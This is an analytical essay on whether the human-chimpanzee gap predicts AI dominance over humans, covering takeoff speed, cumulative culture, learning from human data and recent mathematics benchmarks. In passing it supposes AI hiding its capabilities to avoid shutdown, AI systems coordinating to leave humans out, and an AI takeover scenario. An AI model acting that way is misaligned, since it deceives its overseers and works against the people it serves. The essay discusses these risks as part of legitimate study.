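# Why humans with AI tools are unlike chimpanzees facing humans

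## The chimpanzee argument and the four ways the case of AI differs

The chimpanzee argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share an ancestor that lived some six or seven million years ago, and their brains remain much alike. Yet humans farm, build and govern across the planet, while chimpanzees survive where people leave them forest. Many people who worry about advanced AI conclude that a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans would gain the same sort of power over us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the comparison in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use it again in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

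Critics mostly accept the facts about apes but doubt that those facts carry over to machines that people build, own and train on human writing. There are at least four disanalogies between the two cases, meaning differences that may block an inference from one to the other.

### The argument step by step

Written out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share one basic plan, and ours are about three times larger.
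2. The difference in power between the two species is vast.
3. The difference in brains, small as it looks, brought about the difference in power.
4. An AI somewhat more intelligent than humans would be about as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.
5. Therefore such an AI would stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees.

The premise that human and chimpanzee brains are anatomically similar is sound. In the supplement page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no special engineering module that would explain the moon landings. They grant some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans, which supports planning, but otherwise regard the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware", three or four times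 the size. On a companion page, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they add that it would be hard to tell from the brains alone which kind would produce a society that walks on the moon. HeraldNet's column *Chimps can do something that AI can't* also describes recent experiments suggesting that chimpanzees weigh stronger against weaker evidence and update their beliefs, so at least part of the gap in reasoning is one of degree.

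Hardly anyone disputes the second premise as a description of the present day. The causal premise is harder to establish, and Yudkowsky himself has treated it as an open question. In his post *New report*, which outlines his 2013 technical paper, he lists the problem of how much of the human-chimpanzee gap is due to the greater intelligence of individual humans and how much to a one-time change in the hominid line. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, leans heavily towards the one-time change, calling the gap in understanding and technology a "zero-to-one difference" that cannot happen twice.

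The fourth premise depends heavily on the word "somewhat". Nobody has a scale for measuring the distance from chimpanzee to human and finding the point equally far above us. Size doesn't give us one. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. The figures show, as intended, how quickly AI systems can grow by a factor of three or four, roughly the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain volume. But an increase of more than a hundredfold amounts to about four such steps, and nobody would say GPT-3's abilities exceeded GPT-2's by four times the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Part of the difficulty is that parameters and brain volume are different quantities. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that one more increase of that size may be enough, and add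 that it may not.

### Sudden jumps and dominance

People use the comparison to support two separate claims. The first is that small changes in a mind can bring sudden jumps in ability, and the second is that a small lead in ability brings dominance over those with less.

The claim about jumps is part of the debate over takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprint the main exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff). Yudkowsky wrote there that the discontinuity between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence, a point at which a few last adjustments make a mind far more powerful. He hedged because the two lineages separated long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap might be the sum of many changes with no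 decisive last one. In favour of a threshold, he noted that the two brains have similar gross anatomy and that artefacts suddenly became more sophisticated a few tens of thousands of years ago. He also allowed that all of this might not apply to AI that programmers build. In the 2025 supplement, he and Soares explain the idea with nuclear fission. If each neutron in a pile of uranium produces slightly less than one further neutron, the reaction dies out. If each produces slightly more than one, the reaction keeps growing, although the underlying physics is the same.

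Yudkowsky put the claim about dominance most plainly in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their environment. Yudkowsky answered that this was "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He added that it is not unprecedented to suggest that "big gaps in cognitive ability correspond to big gaps in pragmatic ...".

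The word "big" in Yudkowsky's sentence refers to a gap in ability. Chimpanzees and humans are close in anatomy but far apart in what they can learn, plan and build. A machine only somewhat more able than the best human would have a small lead in ability, whatever its hardware looked like, and the ape case contains no example of a small lead turning into total control. At most it shows that a small anatomical difference can go with a large difference in ability (the claim about jumps), and that a large difference in ability can go with total control. To conclude that a slightly superior AI would dominate, a proponent needs a further premise, for instance that small leads compound because the abler side also invents faster.

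In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that numbers do not make up for quality. He noted that a human has around four times the cranial volume of a chimpanzee, yet four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. Similarly, he held that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not the same as a single mind that has read and connected everything they know. If he is right, eight billion people could lose to a few better minds. The comparison with chimpanzees is weak support for this, though, because he also thought that improvements in the brain's "software" mattered far more than its volume. Four chimpanzees lack something that each human has, and it is unclear that a thousand scientists lack anything comparable.

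The dominance claim also rests on very few cases. The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, which describes itself as "underinformed musings", agrees that humans control the future of chimpanzees but looks at other species of unequal intelligence as well. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions, which are presumably less intelligent but kill them fairly often. The smartest animals in a region generally don't control it either. The essay infers that a qualitative divide separates humans from all other animals, and calls it "a genuinely open question" whether a similar divide lies between humans and future AI.

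Someone can reject the claim about jumps and keep the claim about dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the first. They argue that the speed of takeoff does not affect the outcome, and that it is enough for AI systems to keep improving at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. The two claims are still connected, because if abilities jump at some threshold, an AI slightly better than the best humans may not stay slightly better for long. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of their book, suspects that an assumption of this kind lies behind the book's sharp division between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. He considers such a discontinuity far from certain. The four disanalogies bear mainly on dominance, and most directly on the stage before any such jump.

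### Three terms

Modestly superhuman AI is somewhat more capable than the most capable human, but still comparable. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk), sketches a world with such systems, where each contributes more to technology than the best human geniuses do but less than society as a whole. Her example of a human genius is the mathematician John von Neumann, one of many people who worked on the Manhattan Project. An AI somewhat better than von Neumann would be modestly superhuman, but one that could do the whole project in an afternoon would be well beyond that. Kraus similarly doubts that "moderately superhuman" systems could easily invent the microscopic self-replicating factories in the book's story of an AI takeover.

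A species-like gap is a difference in power so large that the weaker side has no say in its own future. Farmers, loggers, park wardens and legislators decide whether a chimpanzee's forest stays standing, and chimpanzees cannot bargain with them, threaten them or vote them out. A weaker side does not always face such a gap. A small country beside a large one, for example, usually has allies, trade and some ability to inflict losses on an attacker.

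Cumulative culture is knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and improves. Researchers who compare children with apes call this the ratchet effect, a term also used in Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species*, because each gain is kept while the next builds on it. Yudkowsky gave a good example in his reply to Chollet, although he meant it to illustrate differences in cognitive power. He wrote that someone in 1517 who was shown the design of a compressor-based air conditioner could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Over the next five centuries, people's knowledge changed but their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky added that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. His example still shows how far power can grow with no change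 in individual intelligence, and it leaves open how much of the gap between the species grew in the same way.

### Where the two cases differ

First, AI learns from human data. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI systems had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, whereas our ancestors had to develop all three. Second, humans hold the capital and the institutions. Modestly superhuman AI would therefore begin among machines, money and laws that belong to people, and Grace expects its earnings to go to its owners by default. Third, AI may serve competing human factions, such as states, companies or other groups, instead of forming one rival species. Yudkowsky attributed a similar future to Hanson in 2008, while warning that he might be misrepresenting him. In that future, many specialised AIs with human owners trade skills and grow together. Fourth, AI has advantages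 that early humans lacked. Kraus lists switches that flip far faster than neurons fire, much larger memories and the ability to replicate within minutes.

These differences do not all favour humans. Speed and copying clearly help the machines, and the comparison with early humans understates this advantage, since no early human could produce a second adult expert in minutes. Learning from human data could help either side, because AI does not repeat the step from having no cumulative culture to having one, but a new system also starts with much of what we know. Ownership and rivalry among humans favour us only as long as owners can control what they own and factions do not give up that control to beat each other.

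### Which humans to compare with

Much disagreement about the argument arises because people don't say what they are comparing AI with. "Smarter than humans" may mean smarter than one unaided person, smarter than a person who has AI of their own, or smarter than civilisation as a whole. Within a few lines, Kraus quotes the book using two of these meanings, saying that a superintelligence would exceed "every human at almost every mental task" and that it would be "smarter than humanity collectively".

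An AI can beat every individual at every test and still fall far short of what organised people do together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace points out that someone who expects an entity a little smarter than one person to make better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Her figure is rough, because many of those people were not doing research and a few exceptional scientists can matter a great deal. Running many copies of an AI also narrows the gap, since ten thousand instances of a modestly superhuman system are a better match for a large project than one instance is.

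This choice is easy to miss in the ape case. A single human without culture is not much more formidable than a single chimpanzee, but human civilisation is overwhelmingly more powerful than all living chimpanzees together. People who cite "the" gap between the species usually mean the gap between human civilisation and chimpanzees, and then put one machine in civilisation's place.

In the coming years, the best comparison for an AI agent is a person with AI tools, whose abilities improve as the tools do. Grace gives the example of art. An AI agent that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use image generators. The equivalent for chimpanzees would have been to have humans of their own, slightly less able than the humans they faced. Hanson gave a reason in 2008 why nothing like that arose.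 A species boundary is a hard barrier to useful genetic information, so chimpanzees could not acquire the innovations in the human brain, whereas inventions spread among humans by imitation and communication as well as by conquest. Yudkowsky replied that a human cannot take an improved cortical algorithm off the shelf and use it. That is true of brains, but a person can run a machine that contains the better algorithm, as owners of AI systems do.

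Whether this is enough depends on whether the AI does what its owner wants. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would not, because people will lack the skill to keep any of these systems loyal to humanity, and the systems may coordinate with one another and leave humans out. If they are right, the AI that people own should be left out of the human side of the comparison or counted on the AI side, and the fair comparison is between AI and a civilisation without it. If they are wrong, the strongest AI faces people who have everything they already own and run, plus AI that trails it by some number of months (the lag).

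## What human evolution can and cannot show

For most of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated, our ancestors had little more power over the world than other apes did. The gap in power that the chimpanzee argument relies on opened late, and people disagree about why. This disagreement matters for AI because some of the possible causes could also operate in a machine and others could not.

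### Steps from none to some

Vinding grants that humans outperform chimpanzees on a wide range of mental tasks, but he doubts that individual cleverness explains the gap. Chimpanzees have better working memory than we do, and they apparently beat humans at certain video games, including some that involve mazes. Among individual differences, he emphasises humans' ability to learn language, learn a great deal from one another and cooperate closely within their own groups. Those traits made possible cumulative technology and symbolic language, in which people can state an idea such as natural selection and teach it.

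Vinding argues that humans have gone from having none of certain abilities to having some, a step that nobody can take again. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent mind could predict it slightly better but could not be the first to develop physics. Other animals get energy only by digesting food, whereas humans collectively harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. AI might multiply that figure, but Vinding would call the increase a difference of quantity, like the increases humanity already achieves every year.

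The timing supports him, because both steps happened between early humans and modern ones, and early humans presumably had roughly our potential to learn science but nobody to teach them. Grace makes the same point with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, can order drinks from across the oceans. If most of Bob's power comes from what other people worked out before him, a machine with a somewhat better mind than Bob's would gain only a little from being smarter. It would get most of its power from that same knowledge, and AI that learns from human text already has access to some of it.

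Vinding also borrows an argument from Hanson about whether people could understand a superior machine at all. Responding to the idea that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish", Hanson said that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly and have whole sciences of mind, from neuroscience to computer science. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reasoned about an extreme case, a computer built around an entire star, while chimpanzees have no comparable account of human politics. Physics limits how much such a computer could compute, the speed of light delays its messages to other stars, and game theory suggests that different patterns within it would compete for its finite resources.

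A general ability to reason abstractly may not be much help in a contest. The person from 1517 in Yudkowsky's air-conditioner example could reason abstractly as well as we can, but the design would still have meant nothing to them. A patient teacher could have explained it to them in a few days, though no teacher could explain it to a chimpanzee. People facing modestly superhuman AI would be in that person's position. They could also ask an AI of their own to explain, provided it answered honestly.

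AI might open another step from none to some, one that humans have not taken. Whether a change counts as such a step depends on what we measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress on that measure but of no importance to anyone. A step matters only if it also changes something people already cared about. Commenters on the forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* proposed some candidates: an AI could copy a trained mind within minutes, need never lose its expertise to old age, and could be an expert in every field at once. Another participant replied that AI will very likely be much better than humans at passing on knowledge, but that this may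 matter less than the difference between passing on knowledge and not passing it on at all.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological progress, suggests a test for such candidates. If a new ability transformed the economy, it should also produce a jump in older and broader measures, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. The group had verified only about five cases in which a technology jumped ahead by more than roughly ten years of progress at its earlier pace, although it knew of several other likely ones. A second step as large as language would therefore be very unusual among inventions, but language is older than any record of inventions, so we can infer little from the low rate about changes on that scale.

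Vinding's argument has a larger gap because one side can win without any new kind of ability. An opponent with a thousand times our energy supply would not need concepts we cannot grasp to defeat us. He suspects there is less room for improvement above human ability than people imagine, and cites chess, where the span from beginner to champion is much wider than the span from champion to perfect play. But he mainly argues against the idea that one AI will suddenly leave everyone behind, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing for complacency.

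### Selection for usefulness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees abruptly, and he attributes this to what natural selection favors. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for skill at technology, science or accumulating culture. Chimpanzees need these skills only a little in daily life, so simple changes that would have made them much better at them could go unused for a very long time. Intelligence greatly benefits groups of humans, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. Selection also does not favor skills because they will help distant descendants. Once conditions changed so that selection did favor these skills, evolution could improve them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful.

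In the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander draws a comparison with an imaginary company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, and the company seems to have gained a vast new capability. Firms that care about profit don't go years without noticing that they lack a sales department.

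If Christiano is right, AI just short of human ability will, unlike a chimpanzee, do much of what people want from a human-level system, only somewhat worse, and companies will have sold it widely before anything better exists. This matters more for whether AI could dominate humans than the shape of any growth curve does, because people facing the first modestly superhuman AI would already have its slightly weaker predecessors and could use them to defend themselves.

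Christiano expressed his view as a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Neither has happened yet. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In a live exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over OpenAI's programming model Codex, which Yudkowsky thought had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it almost useless, and expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". Coding assistants have since improved through many releases, much as he expected. Yudkowsky said that his confident predictions concerned a later stage, so this progress does not refute him.

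Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, splits Christiano's argument into two questions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*: would simple changes have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and will developers continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems? He put 50% on yes to the first and 30% on yes to the second, but stressed that these estimates were rough. If the answers were independent, the chance of yes to both would be about 15%. That figure probably underrates Christiano's argument, because developers could miss a few simple changes and still make fairly smooth progress.

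Ngo's strongest reason for doubt is that culture may have been of little use to apes until their other abilities had improved enough. He cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how the accuracy of copying affects what a group can retain. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the expected number of copying attempts, up to and including the first failure, is 1/(1 − *p*). That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A species whose memory and social skills improved steadily would therefore find culture of little use for a long time and then suddenly very useful. In that case there was no earlier opportunity that evolution missed, and developers who select for usefulness at every stage could see a similarly sudden gain.

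He gave this explanation a 40% probability. He gave 45% to another, that selection never favoured cultural skills directly. Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, the listener may be deceived, and the speaker may get nothing back. This explanation best fits Christiano's argument, but Ngo noted that altruism raises much the same problems, yet chimpanzees and other animals do behave altruistically, and such behaviour could have started among relatives and spread. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for apes to acquire. If a child's ability to learn language depends on earlier gains in general ability, AI might also pick up important skills quickly once it had the prerequisites.

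Developers can overlook things too. Ngo's example is that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also suspects that nobody would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees without having seen an example. He argues that such oversights are more likely with modern AI because an automatic procedure fills in most of the design and researchers don't understand the result in detail. They may also train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over. But in a footnote he gives a good argument for the other side. People can fill in for whatever an AI lacks, so an AI with uneven skills can be valuable at work, whereas an animal in the wild has to be good at everything it needs to survive. Human-AI teams are therefore a reason to expect useful AI early.

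Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, objected that Ngo was asking how good the search is, while Christiano's point was about what the search is for. Shah argued that even developers as poor at searching as evolution would make smooth progress if they kept judging their systems by usefulness. He compared evolution to a physics student who turns to abstract algebra late and learns it fast because of the physics. A graph of the student's algebra alone would show a sudden leap, but that would not mean the student had been studying algebra badly. Ngo replied with a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. He leaned slightly towards thinking that the monkeys would progress about as abruptly as we did, while Shah expected much smoother progress. Nobody can run that experiment, and Christiano's argument depends almost entirely on its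 result.

### A small change with many effects

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that chimpanzees are nearly useless to us because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and more, and neither other apes nor our ancestors faced selection for skill in all of these. Selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans happened to produce a brain that could also handle nuclear engineering. Since natural selection works by adding genes "and not too many of them", he concludes that a fairly small addition to an ape brain made humans capable in many fields at once, and so there must be designs for minds in which a small change has very wide effects, whatever evolution was selecting for.

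He granted that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for generality. But he rejected the step from "evolution was different" to "progress will be smooth", calling it an argument from ignorance. Having 95% of a technology often brings far less than 95% of its effect. For example, no chimpanzees have built a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon.

The genetic argument is persuasive, but it proves less than it seems to. Genes gave humans the ability to learn metallurgy, but metallurgy itself came from thousands of years of culture. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he said that the brain needed some "added cognitive tech" that did not require new biology. Measuring the effect of the genetic change by what humans can do today therefore credits it with everything people have developed since. Humans can absorb such knowledge and chimpanzees cannot,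 but nobody knows whether a comparable difference could separate humans from a more capable mind.

His other objection bears more directly on who would have useful AI. Regulators and cautious institutions may keep good systems out of use for years, and an AI that expects to be shut down may hide what it can do. Weaker systems would then exist before the stronger ones without having made anyone more capable. Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. So under Christiano's argument, people have capable AI of their own only if they adopt it as it improves.

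Some people also compare evolution with the training of a single AI system. On this view, evolution slowly produced human minds, which learn much faster, and training might likewise create something inside an AI that gains abilities faster than training can add them. People call this sudden gain the sharp left turn. Pope rejects the inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Christiano accepts that training often starts to improve a skill abruptly, so his argument allows for jumps within one system. He denies only that the field as a whole improves this way. The field is usually the better comparison for judging the balance of power, because everyone else would have to rely on other developers' systems, unless one system gets far ahead before anyone notices.

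### One lineage

All this evidence about humans comes from a single lineage, in which brains grew, language appeared, groups became larger and culture began to accumulate. Each change encouraged the others. One commenter on the forum essay, summarising Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, describes how better food preparation allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains. Bigger brains allowed more culture, which made bigger brains even more valuable. It may be a mistake to ask what share of human power comes from the brain. If power is roughly the ability to learn multiplied by the stock of things to learn, neither factor has a share, just as the width of a field doesn't account for a percentage of its area.

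History provides one partial control, because human brains have changed little while human power has changed enormously. On the dates another commenter gives, *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and writing perhaps 5,000, so for over nine-tenths of its existence our species had roughly today's brain but no crops. The first commenter also reports cases from Henrich in which isolated populations shrank below some critical size and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. These comparisons show that group size and inherited knowledge matter a great deal, but not that brains are unimportant, because hunter-gatherers already depended on cooking and other skills learned from one another to a degree that no ape does.

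Some cases from other species count against a general law that the smarter species dominates. Leopards kill chimpanzees, and Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment. These cases count for less against the view that intelligence brings little power below some threshold and a great deal above it, since elephants and gnats would live as they do if that view were true. Gnats are also an odd test, because humans have not defeated them either. Size, numbers and breeding speed matter as well as intelligence, and AI may have some of those advantages.

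Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. The earlier increase had no dramatic result. The later one may have crossed a threshold, or the number of neurons may never have been the main cause of the human advantage. Alexander also converts the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees split into AI time, by scaling 500 million years of animal evolution to the period of AI research since 1955. The seven million years then correspond to about one year of AI research, though he calls the comparison very unlikely and forced. Starting instead with the first primates, about 65 million years ago, would make it seven or eight years.

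AI Impacts says that strengthening the case would require knowing whether individual humans are radically superior to apes on particular mental abilities, whether evolution was indirectly selecting for those abilities, and how much of our success came from them and how much from sharing innovations. Better evidence about apes and early humans could narrow down the answers, but we would still have only one example of a species that built a civilisation.

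The single case of humans and chimpanzees shows that a species-like gap can arise between two creatures with similar brains. How far it should move anyone's estimate for AI is a separate question, and Christiano proposed a way to bound the answer. Suppose the rival explanation, that evolution wasn't selecting for the relevant skills, had probability *s* before we looked at the apes and would have produced the same abrupt jump. Then seeing the human case can multiply the odds on a theory of sudden jumps in intelligence by at most 1/*s*, even if that theory implied the case with certainty. Someone who began with a 20% belief in sudden jumps and thought the rival explanation 50% likely should end no higher than 33%. If they thought it 10% likely, the limit would be about 71%.

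Yudkowsky replied that explanations designed to explain away an awkward fact often deserve low prior probabilities. He is right that the bound does not determine *s*, and the evidence from apes cannot determine it either. After reading the exchange, Alexander thought that people should not put too much weight on the chimpanzee comparison.

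## Learning from human data: what AI inherits and whether it sets a limit

Discussions of the first difference, AI's training on human data, often treat three claims as one: that AI and humans inherit the same knowledge, that a system that learns by imitating people cannot far surpass them, and that such a system will end up with human-like concepts and aims. Any of these could be true without the other two.

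### A shared inheritance

Unlike chimpanzees facing humans, people facing a modestly superhuman AI will have the same books, papers and code that it learned from. The essay *Limits to Learning* asks readers whether they would rather have every research paper of the next fifty years today or an IQ of 200. Anyone who picks the papers thinks the material available to a mind matters more than its intelligence, and humans and AI have much the same material available.

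Pope uses a similar point to explain why human power grew so abruptly. Most of what an ape learns dies with it, while its genes carry over. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. If a culture keeps even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes do. AI developers can't make a comparable gain by keeping learning that was previously lost, because they already spend their computing power on training one large model on the accumulated record, rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. Pope allows that AI might still improve suddenly, by doing AI research or by refining its own training data, but he thinks the human case gives no evidence about how likely that is.

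One reply is that lions also learn hunting from their elders and have built nothing. Passing on some knowledge is evidently not enough, and people still dispute what made the difference in humans. Pope's claim about AI doesn't depend on the answer, because AI arrives after humans have accumulated knowledge, whatever started that accumulation.

Arriving late is also a great advantage for AI. Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before Latin translations of Arabic texts introduced the numerals we use now. A language model learns both systems, along with most other things people have written, in a single training run, while a person may need twenty years of education to master one field. Grace's best guess is that AI will extract more from humanity's stock of information than people do, though some of that information is in habits and factories that no text describes.

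Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would develop new sciences, as humanity did without outside training data. He thinks today's models couldn't. A system that could do it at machine speed would soon know a great deal that people had never seen. People would share that knowledge only if the system's owners could read and understand what it had found.

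### Predicting text and learning from results

Whether the human record also limits AI depends on how a system learns from it. The first stage of building a language model, pretraining, consists of predicting text. Given part of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit, and one sixteenth gives 4 bits. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce that penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

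The model writes by drawing a token from its own probabilities, adding it to the text and running again. Training it on what somebody wrote therefore directly gives it a tendency to write the same thing. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, considers this mechanism strange and unlike anything in people, since hearing a sentence doesn't send commands to the listener's larynx and humans copy one another only when they want to.

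In reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes, the model has no text to copy. It attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result (by running tests on code, for example), and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, whether or not any person would have taken them. Between these two stages, developers usually also train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which pushes it towards answers that raters like.

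Byrnes gives partly invented figures for how much each stage of training contributes. Suppose an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of some difficult theorem. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes to 30%. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten gained, or about 95%, and Byrnes concludes that current models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. But the remaining 5% takes the model from one success in a thousand tries to nearly one in three, which may be what makes it useful for mathematics. The 95% figure is also weak evidence of where learning stops, because training on outcomes can continue after the human examples run out.

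### Whether imitation stops at human level

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* rejects the simplest argument for a ceiling, which is that a model that learns to write like people can't do better than the cleverest of them. It calls this a common confusion, because predicting a text is sometimes much harder than producing it. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) makes the same point with several examples. In one, a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by the two primes. The writer only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the primes from the product would have to factorise it, which is far harder. In another, a scientist just writes down how an experiment came out, but a model predicting the results section has to work out what would happen.

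These examples show that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement past human ability, which refutes the simplest argument that human data sets a limit. They don't show that any real model will surpass humans. Critics gave the example of a rock paper scissors game in which the opponent announces each move beforehand in a strong cipher. Perfect play would require breaking the cipher, but a program trained on this game would probably still win only a third of the time. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed that perfect prediction requires more than human ability, but thought the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had added synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

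How a model reaches its answers also matters. It can predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it can write out the reasoning of a person trying to predict it. Where the written reasoning works better, the model is using human steps, and its success depends partly on how good those steps are. The training task alone doesn't imply any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the model with the brain, which also learns by predicting its next sensory input, although we wouldn't describe someone doing algebra as predicting sensations.

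Byrnes's case for a ceiling is narrower than the one Yudkowsky attacked. He accepts that language models have deep and wide knowledge, and that they can imitate a person called Joe both before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But he argues that they can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not well enough to learn a subject missing from the training data. A commenter objected that this describes a poor imitation of humans, since people invent things and a model that fully imitated them would too. Byrnes and the commenter may disagree less than it seems, because Byrnes thinks that any procedure for sorting good new ideas from bad over a long period would have to select by results, and he doesn't call that imitation.

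AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how far selection by results can go. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and within days it had surpassed what players had worked out over centuries. People have since learned from Go programs. *Limits to Learning* warns against extending AlphaGo Zero's success to every field. Self-play supplied virtually unlimited data because a computer can simulate Go exactly, and each game ended with a clear winner, but most real-world problems offer neither such plentiful data nor such clear results.

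### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is closer to Go than most subjects are, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It also has long lists of unsolved problems, which makes it the best place so far to look for a limit set by human data.

The people who wrote the problems in Tier 4, the hardest standard level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, know the answers. A perfect score would therefore show only that AI had caught up with specialists on questions they had settled. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems, or 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces the model of September 2026, claims 98%. Epoch changed the problems between these two results. According to systems-analysis.ru, the June 2026 version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. If OpenAI counted only the 41 private ones, Astra missed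 one. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the earlier 48 problems, with solutions.

Problems listed as open can mislead too, because some have already been solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open. As SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, the model had found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, didn't know about. This was an impressive use of existing human work, but it isn't evidence about whether AI can go beyond that work.

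Better evidence came in 2026 from Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, in which a language model proposes a proof in Lean, and Lean reports any errors so that the model can try again. The system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years, according to the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). A simpler agent that only alternated between the language model and Lean later solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. The solved problems were in areas where mathematicians had already put much of the background into Lean, and problems that need extensive new theory remained out of reach.

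Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a stricter test. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems open in August 2026, and required that a solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no internet connection. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra initially solved two problems and four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a cost of over $220,000, while 172 attempts on other problems failed.

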